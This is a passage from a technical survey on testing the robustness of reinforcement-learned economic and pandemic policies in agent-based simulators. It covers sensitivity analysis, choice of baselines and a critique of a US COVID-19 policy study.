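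Changing every parameter by the same percentage can test some of them too narrowly. A range of plus or minus 50% covers about two standard deviations either side of the mean for the workforce parameter, which is reasonable. For the capital parameter, it covers only half a standard deviation either side, so the test would leave out many values consistent with the data.

Drawing whole sets of parameter values from the posterior is better than giving each parameter a separate range. Errors in different parameters may be correlated, in which case separate ranges produce combinations that the data rule out. *Neural Network-Based Parameter Estimation of a Labour Market Agent-Based Model* (Lopes Alves, Dyer and colleagues, 2026) estimated three parameters of a model of US workers moving between occupations, then re-ran the model with 100 sets of values from the most probable region. A policy tester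 can similarly draw sets from the full posterior, run both policies with each set, and count how often the learned one does better. The correlations in this model were weak, at most 0.24, so separate ranges would have done little harm here.

A posterior can be much too wide or too narrow. Lopes Alves and colleagues fitted their model to data it had generated from known parameter values, and obtained a broader posterior when they summarised the data with ten standard statistics than when a neural network learned the summary. *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* (2026) applies a check called simulation-based calibration to a model of a financial market. The modeller draws many parameter values from the prior, simulates data from each, and computes a posterior for each data set. If the method is sound, the value that generated the data is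 equally likely to take any rank among draws from the posterior. The paper notes that passing this check does not establish that the posterior is accurate overall.

The check also uses only simulated data, so it cannot detect wrong equations. With enough data, a simulator that omits tax evasion will yield a very narrow posterior around the wrong elasticity. Wiese and colleagues' posterior has a related limitation because it fixes three on-off features of the model at the settings that forecast best, although the other seven combinations may forecast nearly as well. A tester should widen the posterior range when independent studies disagree by more than its width, and should also try the other settings.

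### Changing parameters singly, jointly or globally

The simplest design changes one parameter at a time and leaves the rest at their calibrated values. It takes little compute and the results are easy to interpret, but it can pass a policy that would fail if two parameters were both modestly wrong. In the tax model with hidden income, the learned rate raises 27% more revenue than the baseline before any parameter is changed.

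| Elasticity $e$ | Hiding parameter $a$ | Revenue, learned rate | Revenue, baseline | Learned rate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.535 | 0.420 | +27% |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.420 | 0.379 | +11% |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.364 | 0.336 | +8% |
| 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.286 | 0.303 | −6% |

Each error erases more than half of the lead, so the two together more than erase it. Errors can also amplify each other. Blando and colleagues changed one parameter at a time and found that three parameters governing how firms switch between forecasting rules had very little effect, but they point out that these parameters may still matter in combination.

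A joint grid tests every combination of the chosen parameter values. It is the best design for two or three parameters because it shows where the learned policy stops outperforming the policies it is compared with. With five values per parameter, two parameters require 25 combinations, but ten require almost ten million.

Global sensitivity methods sample the whole range of all parameters without trying every combination. *Morris screening* starts at a random point in the range, changes one parameter by a step $\Delta$, and records the elementary effect

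$$\frac{D(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_i+\Delta,\dots,\theta_d) - D(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_d)}{\Delta}$$

where $D$ is the learned policy's lead and $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_d$ are the parameters. From the new point it changes the next parameter, and so on until all have changed once. The tester repeats this from $r$ starting points, at a cost of $r(d+1)$ settings. The average size of a parameter's elementary effects measures its influence. A large spread among them means that its influence depends on the values of other parameters or on its own. If $D$ is the logarithm of the revenue ratio in the original tax model, the effect of $e$ is $\ln 0.4$, or −0.92, from every starting point, and the effect of $B$ is always zero.

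*Sobol' indices* divide the variance of the lead among the parameters. The first-order index and the total-effect index of parameter $i$ are

$$S_i = \frac{\text{Var}(\text{E}[D \mid \theta_i])}{\text{Var}(D)}, \qquad S_{T_i} = \frac{\text{E}[\text{Var}(D \mid \theta_{\sim i})]}{\text{Var}(D)}$$

where $\theta_{\sim i}$ means all parameters except the $i$-th. The first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the tester learned the true value of $\theta_i$. The total-effect index is the share that would remain if the tester learned every value except $\theta_i$, so it includes the parameter's interactions with others, as *SSRCA* (2025), a paper on sensitivity analysis of agent-based models, explains. A parameter with a total-effect index near zero can safely stay at its calibrated value. With the usual sampling scheme, due to Saltelli, $N$ base samples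 cost $N(d+2)$ settings.

| Design | Number of settings for ten parameters |
|---|---|
| One at a time, five values each | 41 |
| Morris screening, $r = 20$ | 220 |
| Sobol' indices, $N = 1{,}000$ | 12,000 |
| Joint grid, five values each | 9,765,625 |

These figures are consistent with the number of runs used in practice. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (2025) cites a Sobol' analysis of a seven-parameter dengue model that took about 16,000 runs, and one that took more than 10,000 runs to analyze a few parameters of a COVID-19 model. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) notes that Sobol' indices also need independent parameters and a single number as output. If the parameters are correlated, Shapley effects can be used to divide the variance instead, according to *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model*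 (2026).

The choice between global methods probably matters less than the choice of parameter ranges. Newman and colleagues compared seven methods on three environmental models and found that they produced generally similar parameter rankings. They describe the ranges as "particularly critical" for every method. However, their models were deterministic, while most agent-based models give a different result on each run.

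Random variation between runs can mislead a global analysis. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* reports that eFAST, a relative of the Sobol' method, wrongly attributed this variation to the parameters. *From Model-Based Screening to Data-Driven Surrogates* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how much the output varies at identical settings before screening any parameters. The last stage of its method fits a surrogate, a fast statistical approximation of the simulator, and runs the computationally intensive analysis on it. Faster simulators also reduce computing time. *BeforeIT.jl* runs a model of the Austrian economy about 20 times as fast as the original code with 8,000 agents, and 43 times as fast with eight million.

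The number of runs at each setting should depend on the smallest difference that matters. Blando and colleagues fixed the precision they wanted in advance, such as an error margin of 0.5 percentage points on an unemployment rate of about 4.7%, and let the software add runs until it reached that precision. This took between 1,450 and 14,000 runs on average, depending on the parameter and the output, while researchers often use only 50 or 100. A policy tester can need far fewer runs if both policies face the same random shocks. If their results then have a correlation of 0.9, estimating the difference between them to a given precision takes a tenth as many runs as with independent shocks.

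These variance measures don't directly show whether the ranking of policies changes. Over the range of plus or minus 50%, $e$ accounts for all the variance in the tax model's revenue ratio but never changes which policy wins. Borgonovo, Pangallo and colleagues (2022) distinguish whether a result is robust from which inputs matter most, how they interact and in which direction they push the result. It is sensible to discard most of the parameters with Morris screening, then run a joint grid on the two or three that most affect the winning policy's lead.

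### Freezing or retraining the policy

A frozen policy keeps the weights it learned in the calibrated simulator. Running it in a perturbed simulator shows the results a government would get if it adopted the policy and the calibrated simulator were wrong. Retraining the policy in each perturbed simulator shows what the method would have found if the modeller had known the true parameters.

At $e = 0.6$, a frozen policy still charges 80% and raises 0.305, less than the baseline's 0.330. A retrained policy charges 62.5% and raises 0.347. Retraining finds the best rate for every value of $e$, so the retrained policy always raises at least as much as any fixed rate, however bad the original calibration was. A claim of robustness must therefore be based on the frozen policy's results.

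Retraining is still useful for measuring regret, which requires the best policy for each perturbed economy. Here the frozen policy's regret is 0.347 − 0.305, or 0.042. In a large simulator, reinforcement learning may not find the best policy, and regret will then look smaller than it is. If the measured regret is negative, retraining has certainly missed the best policy, because the frozen policy can't do better than the best one.

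The usual choice is to freeze the planner and let the agents relearn their behaviour in each perturbed simulator, because real people would adapt to the economy they live in. If the agents are frozen too, they keep behaving as they learned to in the original simulator, and the test mixes their mistakes with the planner's. Relearning takes a lot of compute, although agents that start from their existing weights should need far fewer samples than untrained ones. If people are likely to adapt slowly, a tester can also run the test with frozen agents to represent the first months after a reform.

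### A baseline that can react

A learned policy with frozen weights can still make different decisions when a perturbation changes what it observes about the economy, but a baseline copied from the historical record cannot. In the pandemic test by Trott and colleagues, the learned policies reacted to each perturbed epidemic while the real-world policies stayed as recorded. In such a comparison, part of the learned policy's lead may come from being allowed to react, which any real government would also do.

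The comparison in the tax example changes greatly if the baseline can react. The government could charge 50% in one year and 55% in the next, then calculate $e$ from the fall in income. If $e$ is 0.6, income falls by about 6%, and the government then sets the rate at $1/(1+e)$, which is 62.5%. From the third year on, it collects the most revenue possible. This is more than the learned rate collects unless $e$ is exactly 0.25, when the two tie. The reactive baseline therefore wins even in the rest of the range where the learned rate always beat a fixed 50%.

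This baseline is unrealistically good, because people in the example respond to the tax at once and no recessions or measurement errors hide its effect. A real tax authority would learn $e$ slowly and imprecisely. But a simple rule that learns from experience is still a much harder test than a constant. For a central bank, the equivalent is an interest-rate rule that responds to current inflation, rather than the sequence of rates the bank actually set.

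Another useful baseline is a simple rule tuned in the same simulator. If a tuned two-parameter rule does nearly as well as a neural network, most of the gain came from tuning. The simple rule may then be the better choice, since officials can explain it and it has fewer ways to exploit errors in the simulator.

### What to report

A single average hides most of a perturbation test's findings, so the full results for the frozen tax rate against the fixed baseline are below. The tester computed the differences before rounding.

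| $e$ | Learned rate | Baseline | Lead | Best possible | Regret, learned | Regret, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.654 | 0.459 | +0.196 | 0.675 | 0.021 | 0.217 |
| 0.25 | 0.535 | 0.420 | +0.115 | 0.535 | 0 | 0.115 |
| 0.375 | 0.437 | 0.386 | +0.052 | 0.447 | 0.009 | 0.061 |
| 0.5 | 0.358 | 0.354 | +0.004 | 0.385 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| 0.6 | 0.305 | 0.330 | −0.025 | 0.347 | 0.042 | 0.017 |

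The level of revenue matters because a government has to fund its spending. Revenue falls by half over this range under the learned rate and by less than a third under the baseline. The lead shows which policy to prefer at each value of $e$, and regret shows how much a better estimate of $e$ would be worth.

"Worst case" can mean the lowest revenue or the largest regret, and here the two lead to opposite choices. If $e$ may lie anywhere from 0.125 to 0.6, the learned rate's lowest revenue is 0.305 and the baseline's is 0.330, so a government that wants to protect its minimum revenue should keep the baseline. But the learned rate's largest regret is 0.042 and the baseline's is 0.217, so a government that wants to avoid losing a lot of revenue by setting the rate too high or too low should adopt the learned rate. If all values in the range are equally likely, the learned rate also raises more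 revenue on average, by 0.067. Reporting all three comparisons lets the government decide which criterion to use.

The break-even point is the size of error at which the learned policy stops beating the baseline. Setting the two revenues equal gives $2.5^e = 1.6$, so

$$e = \frac{\ln 1.6}{\ln 2.5} \approx 0.51$$

The learned rate is better as long as the true elasticity is less than about twice the calibrated one. This break-even point does not depend on the range the tester chose, unlike a verdict of "robust". Readers can compare it with published estimates, including new ones as they appear. With two uncertain parameters, the break-even point becomes a line. In the version with hidden income, the learned rate stops being better at $a = 0.53$ if $e$ is 0.25, at $a = 0.28$ if $e$ is 0.40, and at $a = 0$ if $e$ is 0.51.

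Reinforcement learning starts from random weights, so retraining with another seed usually produces a somewhat different policy. Policies that score almost equally in the simulator can differ a lot in how much error they withstand. Suppose three training runs end at rates of 75%, 80% and 85%. At $e = 0.25$ their revenues are within about 1% of one another, because revenue changes little near its maximum, but their break-even points are 0.58, 0.51 and 0.44. A tester should therefore perturb the simulator for each trained policy separately and report the spread. Rerunning one trained policy with different random shocks only measures how much luck affects that policy's score.

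### Common design faults

Many faults in a perturbation test leave traces in the published report.

| Fault | Trace in the report |
|---|---|
| The range ends too early | The lead shrinks steadily towards one edge of the grid and is still positive there |
| The range has no empirical basis | Every parameter changes by the same round percentage, and the report cites no estimates |
| The parameters affect all policies alike | Welfare varies widely, but the lead in per cent hardly changes |
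| The test omits combined errors | Each parameter has its own chart, and no chart varies two together |
| The tester retrained the policy each time | The learned policy wins at every setting, and the methods section describes training in each perturbed simulator |
| The baseline cannot react | The baseline is a constant or a historical sequence, while the learned policy observes current conditions |
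| There are too few runs | The winner changes back and forth between neighbouring settings, or the leads have no error margins |
| The tester picked one training seed | The report describes a single trained policy, or the best of several |

A reader can sometimes estimate a missing break-even point from the published numbers. If a report on the tax example only covered changes of up to plus or minus 50%, it would show leads of 0.196, 0.115 and 0.052 at elasticities of 0.125, 0.25 and 0.375. The lead falls by 0.081, then by 0.063. If it next falls by about 0.05, it will be almost gone at an elasticity of 0.5, which is very close to the true break-even point.

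## A worked case: perturbing a model of US pandemic policy

Trott and colleagues' 2021 study of pandemic policy includes an early published perturbation test of a learned economic policy. The study came from Salesforce, the software company behind the AI Economist, and used that system's two-level training. The researchers asked how strictly each US state should have restricted public life during COVID-19 and how much the federal government should have paid people during that time.

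### The simulated pandemic

The simulation contains 52 governments. The 50 states and Washington, D.C., each choose a stringency level, a single number for how far they close schools, businesses and public life. The federal government is the planner and pays subsidies to residents. Each government's welfare is a weighted sum of a health index, which falls as people die, and an economic index, which falls as people lose income. Subsidies change how much income residents lose when their state closes, so they also affect how willing states are to close.

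The epidemic follows an SIR model, which divides a state's population into people who are susceptible, infected or recovered. If $S$ and $I$ are the susceptible and infected shares, then each day a share $\beta S I$ of the population catches the disease and a share $\gamma I$ stops being infectious. The recovery rate $\gamma$ is one divided by the average length of an infection in days. The transmission rate $\beta$ is a linear function of the stringency $x$ that the state chose 29 days earlier:

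$$\beta_t = \beta_0 - k\,x_{t-29}$$

Here $\beta_0$ is the transmission rate without restrictions, and $k$ is the strength of the response to them.

In the model, unemployment depends on past changes in stringency, which pass through several filters. Each filter is a weighted sum that gives older changes less weight. A fast-decaying filter can represent layoffs in the first weeks of a closure, and a slow one can represent jobs that take a year to come back. Because the filters act on changes in stringency, not its level, the job losses from a closure eventually disappear even if the state never reopens. A learned policy could exploit this by closing early and staying closed.

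The policies are log-linear, meaning that the logarithm of the probability of choosing a given stringency level is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of the figures the government observes. Researchers can tell from the weights which figures matter, and Trott and colleagues found that the successful policies responded strongly to changes in recovery and vaccination rates.

### The result before any perturbation

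In the fitted simulator, the learned policies raised federal welfare by 4.7% compared with governments' actual policies. Thirty-three of the 51 state-level governments were better off, so the other 18 had no reason to prefer the learned policies. The percentage is hard to interpret because federal welfare is a weighted sum of two indices, which has no natural zero. Adding a constant to either index would change the 4.7% without changing the outcome.

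The learned federal policy paid $35 billion in subsidies, compared with $630 billion under the historical policy, a difference of about $1,800 per US resident. A saving that large depends heavily on the simulator's assumption about how much a subsidy is worth to its recipients.

The comparison also gives the learned policies the benefit of hindsight. They were trained in a simulator fitted to what happened in 2020, while a governor in March 2020 did not know how fast the virus would spread or how well closures would work. Part of the 4.7% may therefore come from information that nobody had at the time.

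### The test

Trott and colleagues then multiplied the simulator's response of transmission to stringency by factors from 0.85 to 1.15, and its response of unemployment to stringency by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. They had trained the policies with both factors at 1 and did not retrain them. The learned policies still produced higher welfare than the historical ones for most combinations of the two factors, but the gains vanished when both responses were far from their fitted values.

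Trott and colleagues were right to freeze the policies, compare them with an alternative at every setting and vary the two responses jointly. The policies failed where both responses were badly wrong, so varying one at a time could easily have missed the failures.

The perturbation tests kept the policies of both levels of government fixed, which is appropriate for recommending policies to all 52 governments together. If only the federal government adopted its learned policy, the states would respond to the subsidies in their own ways, so testing that case would require letting the state governments relearn their policies.

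### Why 15% is a large error

A range of plus or minus 15% looks narrow beside the 50% for unemployment. Invented values for the epidemic show why it isn't. Suppose that $\beta_0$ is 0.25, $k$ is 0.2, stringency runs from 0 to 1, and an infection lasts 14 days on average, so that $\gamma$ is 1/14. The reproduction number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects while nobody is immune, is $\beta/\gamma$. At a stringency of 0.9,

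$$\frac{0.25 - 0.2 \times 0.9}{1/14} = 0.07 \times 14 = 0.98$$

This reproduction number is just below 1, so the epidemic slowly shrinks. If the response is 15% weaker, $k$ falls to 0.17 and the reproduction number rises to 1.36. Infections then double about every 27 days and reach ten times their starting number after 90 days. If the state kept its stringency at 0.9 indefinitely, nearly half the population would eventually catch the disease.

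| Stringency | Response 15% weaker | Response as fitted | Response 15% stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 2.10 | 1.89 |
| 0.9 | 1.36 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 0.70 | 0.28 |

The same error matters much more under strict policies than under moderate ones. At a stringency of 0.5, weakening the response by 15% raises the reproduction number by 10%, but at 0.9 it raises it by 39%. A strict policy removes most of the transmission, so a modest error in the amount removed changes the small remainder by a large percentage.

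With the weaker response, even complete closure leaves the reproduction number at 1.12, so a state that notices its mistake can slow the epidemic but cannot stop it through restrictions alone. In this example, restrictions stop being enough once the response is about 11% weaker than fitted, which is within the 15% range. Beyond that point, the state has to wait for immunity or a vaccine.

Errors in the unemployment response don't compound in this way. If the modeller expects a closure to add six percentage points to unemployment, but the response is 50% stronger than expected, the closure adds about nine. That is a serious loss, but in this model unemployed people don't cause others to lose their jobs, whereas infected people infect others. Changing both responses by the same percentage would therefore have been a poor way to test them equally hard.

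### Did the ranges match the uncertainty?

We could know whether an error of 15% would do a lot of damage without knowing whether the real error could be larger. The paper reports how well the simulator matched the data, but it does not derive either range from the uncertainty of the fit.

| Year | Variance explained, unemployment | Variance explained, deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 80% | 39% |
| 2021 | 54% | 35% |

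The simulator was much worse at reproducing deaths than unemployment. It explained 39% of the variance in deaths, so its typical error was 78% (the square root of 0.61) as large as the typical variation in deaths. Yet the epidemic response was perturbed over a narrower range than the economic response.

These figures don't translate directly into an error in $k$. A response can be estimated precisely from noisy outcomes if there are enough of them, and 51 jurisdictions supply a fair amount of data. The estimated response could also be wrong even if the model fit well. But a model that leaves 61% of the variance in deaths unexplained gives no grounds for ruling out a 30% error in $k$, which in the example would bring the reproduction number to 1.74. Trott and colleagues' results don't show how the learned policies would perform in that case.

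*Optimal policies for mitigating pandemic costs* (2020) computed the best lockdown policy under the best-case and worst-case transmission and recovery rates consistent with German case counts. The shape of the policy stayed much the same. Because the paper recomputed the policy for each set of rates, this result does not show how much harm a fixed policy would do if those rates were wrong. The paper does report that the policy leads to a shortage of intensive-care beds if the planner underestimates how many people are infected at the start.

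The share of the grid that shows gains also can't be read as the probability of gains in the real economy, because the two errors may well occur together. Both responses were estimated from the same stringency figures. If those figures contain random errors about how far states really closed, both fitted responses will be too weak, just as misreported incomes weaken an estimated spending response. That would put the real economy towards a corner of the grid, and the gains vanished when both factors were far from 1.

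### A baseline that could not react

The historical policies stayed as recorded at every setting while the learned ones reacted, which favours the learned policies whether the response is weaker or stronger. To illustrate with the invented values, suppose a state's recorded stringency is 0.9. If the response is 15% weaker, infections multiply tenfold in 90 days under the recorded policy, but would roughly double if the government reacted by closing completely (leaving aside the 29-day delay). If the response is 15% stronger, a government could relax to about 0.78 and still keep the reproduction number at 1, but the recorded policy keeps the stricter closure and its economic cost.

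This advantage grows towards the edges of the grid, and the published comparison cannot separate it from the quality of the policies. A baseline that reacted might even have won in places where the recorded one lost.

### What the test never varied

The test did not cover the federal subsidies, so it cannot show whether spending $35 billion would still be better than spending $630 billion if people needed the money more than the simulator assumes. The weights on health and the economy also stayed fixed. Several features of the epidemic could have changed the result too.

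With the invented values, an unrestricted outbreak grows about 180-fold in the 29 days before a closure takes effect. If the true delay is a week longer, it grows by a further factor of 3.5. *Optimal, near-optimal, and robust epidemic control* (2020) models a single 28-day intervention in a COVID-like epidemic. Started at the best time, the intervention cuts the peak from about 30% of the population infected at once to under 15%. Started a week late, it barely lowers the peak. The learned policies can act more than once, so a timing error should do less damage, but Trott and colleagues' grid does not show how much less.

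An SIR model rules out reinfection by assuming that people who recover stay immune. This assumption matters especially here because the learned policies respond strongly to the recovery rate. If immunity fades, a rising number of recovered people is a weaker reason to reopen than it was in training, but the policy has no way to detect the change.

The US model simulates a separate epidemic in each state, so infections never cross state borders. If ten infected travellers arrived each day in a state with a reproduction number of 0.98, its epidemic would settle at about 7,000 active infections instead of dying out. *A dynamic approach to support outbreak management using reinforcement learning* (Kao, Chu and colleagues, 2024) includes this kind of spread in a model of Tokyo, Osaka, Okinawa and Hokkaido, where a transport hub connects the regions' separate epidemics. Adding it to the US model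 would also give each state a reason to consider its neighbours' policies.

The model does not include public fatigue, so a stringency of 0.9 reduces transmission by as much in the tenth month as in the first. If people complied less over time and the response lost 5% of its strength every three months, it would be 14% weaker after nine months, and the reproduction number in the example would have risen from 0.98 to 1.34. A constant factor of 0.85 is an imperfect substitute for declining compliance because it weakens the response from the start, when the state may still have time to adjust.

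*Noisy observations.* The learned policies received exact figures for the state of the epidemic. Real governments had to rely on test results, which missed many infections, especially early on. The finding about intensive-care beds in *Optimal policies for mitigating pandemic costs* suggests that this kind of error can be harmful. The paper also found that its optimal policy was more sensitive to the total number of infected people than to how they divided between young and old.

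### What the researchers claimed

Trott and colleagues did not recommend their policies for real use. In a post accompanying the paper, Salesforce's *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist*, they called the work a proof of concept and wrote that the simulations were "not designed to inform, evaluate, or develop real-world policy". They added that the data might not capture effects on vulnerable groups.

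Before publication, Salesforce commissioned an ethical and human rights assessment from an outside organisation, Business for Social Responsibility. The organisation warned that a simulation gives its results "a veneer of precision and objectivity", which could lead officials to adopt them without external checks. It also warned that a government could adjust the parameters until the simulation supported the policy it already wanted. A tester can bias a perturbation test in the same way by choosing the ranges after seeing the results.

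In response, Salesforce kept interactive controls off the public website, required people to state their intended use before getting the code, and published a "simulation card" describing the data and limitations.

Zheng and colleagues were less cautious in an award entry for a research centre under the auspices of UNESCO. They wrote that their policies cut COVID-19 deaths "by 3x" in simulation with similar unemployment, and that the simulation held "significant promise" for the real world because it fitted historical outcomes well. But the simulator explains 39% of the variance in deaths, which is not a good fit, and this weakness affects the large reduction in simulated deaths more than any other figure.

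### What a better test could fix

Most of these faults have remedies that need no new theory, and several need only more runs of the same simulator.

| Fault | Remedy | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges not based on the fit | Draw sets of parameters from a posterior, and fit 2020 and 2021 separately to see how far the responses move | Recalibration |
| Baseline cannot react | Fit a log-linear rule to the states' recorded decisions and let it respond to each perturbed epidemic | One extra fit for the baseline |
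| Fixed delay and constant compliance | Vary the 29 days, and add a rate at which the response fades | Two more parameters |
| Permanent immunity and isolated states | Add a rate of reinfection and a rate of travel, both zero in the original | New equations and data on travel |
| Exact observations | Hide some infections from the policies and report the rest late | A model of testing |
| Untested value of subsidies | Vary how much a dollar of subsidy adds to welfare, and find the break-even point | One more parameter |
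| Hindsight | Fit the simulator only to data available at each date | Repeated calibration and training |

The fitted baseline would be especially informative because it would have the same form as the learned policies and could receive the same observations. Any lead the learned policies kept over it would therefore come from better weights. If the lead disappeared, their original advantage would have come mostly from being able to react.

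Computing time is not a serious obstacle. *WarpDrive* (2021) reports that one graphics processor ran 60 copies of the COVID-19 simulation at 24 times the speed of a 16-CPU machine. *Enabling High Data Throughput Reinforcement Learning on GPUs* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports about 120,000 steps a second with 1,000 copies, each of which can have its own settings. If a step is one day, a Sobol' analysis with 12,000 settings and 100 one-year runs at each would take about an hour per policy. Both papers used the simulation to measure speed and did not repeat the robustness test. The original code, Salesforce's *Foundation + AI Economist*, has been read-only since November 2023, so others can still copy it but Salesforce no longer maintains it.

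### Later studies of pandemic policy

One successor, *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (2025), replaces hand-picked ranges with uncertainty estimated from data. Its planner can change policy every ten days over 300 days, and it keeps 500 candidate parameter sets that it updates as new data arrive. One of its policies switches between levels of restriction at three thresholds. The planner chooses the thresholds that perform best on average over 25 parameter sets drawn from the current posterior. Exceeding 5,000 intensive-care beds carries a very large penalty.

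This removes much of the hindsight, because the planner's estimates at each date depend on the data up to then. The planner also accounts for parameter error when choosing the policy, whereas Trott and colleagues only measured the effect of such error afterwards. But the experiments still use epidemics generated by the model itself, so they cannot reveal a mechanism that the model lacks.

*A Two-Stage Simulation Framework for Evaluating AI Policy Recommendations* (Abdollahi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) uses records from 186 countries. Its learned policy earned a cumulative reward of about 12.5% over 100 weeks, compared with 9.5% for the governments' actual decisions. The policy never chose a strict lockdown, although the reward counts infections, deaths and recoveries and does not penalize restrictions. A likely explanation is that governments imposed strict lockdowns when their epidemics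 were already getting worse, so lockdowns appear alongside bad outcomes in the records. A policy that learned from this association would avoid lockdowns even if they worked. Abdollahi and colleagues caution that the model leaves out many of the measures governments used and constraints they faced.

The second stage of their framework uses a separate epidemic model, but the researchers trained the policy again in that model. The result shows that the method can find a good policy in either model. It doesn't show how the policy from the first stage would perform in the second model, which is the kind of test that Trott and colleagues' policies never had.

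Such gaps are common in this field. *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control* (Bolshov and Chumachenko, 2026) reviews 13 journal articles, not including Trott and colleagues' paper. It found that learned policies did better than rule-based or historical baselines across various settings, but that calibration varied in rigour and few studies analysed uncertainty or robustness in any depth. Most of those gains have therefore been tested less than the 4.7% gain in the US model.

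## Testing the policy on people who behave differently from the simulated ones

Trott and colleagues changed how strongly infections and unemployment respond to restrictions, but they kept every government's trained policy unchanged in their test. In a tax simulator, the outcome depends mostly on what people decide to do, so a tester also needs to change how the simulated people behave.

When people respond to one another, small differences in preferences can change how a whole population behaves. Suppose 100 taxpayers each have a threshold, the number of others who must be hiding income before they do so too. The first person's threshold is zero, the second's is one, the third's is two, and so on up to 99. The first person hides income, which brings in the second, and eventually all 100 do it. If the first person were slightly more honest and also waited for one other, nobody would hide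 income. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, a difference no survey could detect. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used the same arithmetic to explain why one crowd riots and a nearly identical one doesn't. A planner trained on the more honest population would overestimate the tax revenue from the other.

The damage can be large even with a single taxpayer. *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (Zhao, Trott and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a two-player game called Samuelson's game. The payoffs below come from the paper, but the labels for the choices are invented.

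| | Taxpayer reports exactly | Taxpayer reports roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned tax | Government 100, taxpayer 100 | Government 50, taxpayer 99 |
| Plain tax | Government 99, taxpayer 100 | Government 99, taxpayer 99 |

The taxpayer does better by reporting exactly, so a government that trusts her to do so chooses the fine-tuned tax and expects 100. But she loses only 1 by reporting roughly, and the government then loses 50. If she reports roughly with probability $q$, the government can expect $100 - 50q$ from the fine-tuned tax, which is less than the plain tax's 99 when $q$ exceeds 2%.

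### Limiting how irrational people can be

A worst-case test needs some limit on behaviour, because if the agents may do anything at all, they can stop working and every tax fails. Zhao and colleagues, whose method was called ERMAS in an earlier version, limit each agent's own regret. This is the utility that an agent loses by not switching to its best alternative, and it is separate from the planner's regret in the earlier sections. If $x$ is the joint behaviour of all the agents and $x_{-i}$ is the behaviour of everyone except agent $i$, then

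$$\text{Reg}_i(x) = \max_{a_i} u_i(a_i, x_{-i}) - u_i(x)$$

The joint behaviour is an *ε-coarse correlated equilibrium* if $\text{Reg}_i(x) \le \varepsilon$ for every agent. "Correlated" means the agents may coordinate, for instance by reacting to the same news. "Coarse" means an agent only considers switching to one fixed alternative before it hears the news. When $\varepsilon$ is zero, no agent can gain from such a switch. A larger $\varepsilon$ allows agents to miss larger gains.

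Let $X_\varepsilon(p)$ be the set of all such behaviours under policy $p$. This is a behavioural uncertainty set, a list of everything that people might do in response to the policy. The planner looks for the policy with the best worst case:

$$\max_p \min_{x \in X_\varepsilon(p)} W(p, x)$$

In Samuelson's game, the taxpayer's regret equals the probability that she reports roughly. An $\varepsilon$ of just over 0.02 is therefore enough to make the plain tax the better choice.

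One attraction of this set is that it covers several kinds of departure from the simulated agents. If people stop looking for improvements once they are within $\gamma$ of their best option, their regret is at most $\gamma$. If the modeller's estimate of every payoff is wrong by at most $\gamma$, a person who does what is best for her has a regret of at most $2\gamma$ according to the modeller's figures. (The formula in Zhao and colleagues' paper puts the factor of 2 on the first case instead of the second, so it allows too little for wrong preferences.)

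The allowance for people who plan ahead is much less useful. It equals the largest payoff divided by one minus the discount factor. For a discount factor of 0.5 or more, the allowance is at least as large as any possible regret, so the set excludes nothing.

A limit on regret also describes some human behaviour poorly. A worker who turns down a well-paid job because she finds the offer insulting gives up a lot of income. An $\varepsilon$ large enough to include her choice also includes many choices that nobody would make. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Gai and colleagues, 2025) still lists the choice of uncertainty set among the field's open challenges. Zhao and colleagues suggest that future work could build such sets from historical data or expert knowledge.

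### Training agents to hurt the planner

Finding the worst behaviour in the set is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it in reasonable time for every large game. Zhao and colleagues prove that an approximation is possible in *smooth* games. Let $c_i$ be agent $i$'s cost and $C$ the overall cost. A game is smooth if there are constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ such that, for any current behaviour $x$ and any alternative $x^*$,

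$$\sum_i \text{E}[c_i(x_i^*, x_{-i})] \le \lambda\,\text{E}[C(x^*)] + \mu\,\text{E}[C(x)]$$

On the left-hand side, each agent switches to its part of the alternative while the others carry on as before. Smoothness limits how much the others can hurt an agent that switches. One example of a smooth game is a road network where the delay on each road grows in proportion to the number of cars. For such games, the theorem guarantees behaviour that does at least 40% as much harm as the worst equilibrium, less a small error. The theorem requires smoothness in both the original game and a version where every agent's only aim is to hurt the planner.

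This guarantee doesn't extend to the tax experiment. Zhao and colleagues write in their appendix that the theorem's algorithm has no known implementation for any of their experiments, because it relies on a learning procedure that scales badly. They replace that procedure with ordinary reinforcement learning and repeat four steps:

1. Copy the agents and let the copies train briefly for their own utility under the current tax. The improvement in an agent's reward is an estimate of its regret.
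2. Compare this estimate with $\varepsilon$. If the regret is too high, raise the weight $\lambda_i$ on the agent's own utility. Otherwise, lower it. (This $\lambda_i$ is unrelated to the smoothness constant.)
3. Train the original agents on the reward $(\lambda_i u_i - W)/(1 + \lambda_i)$, which pays them for their own utility and for reducing social welfare.
4. Train the planner, at a slower learning rate, to raise social welfare against these agents.

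In the tax experiment, $\lambda_i$ starts at 20, so each agent initially gives its own utility 20 times as much weight as harm to the planner. This weight has to keep adjusting, because when the researchers held it constant in a small test game, the agents never reached some of the most harmful behaviours. The paper prints the update in step 2 with a minus sign that would have the opposite of the intended effect, so anyone re-implementing the method should check the released code.

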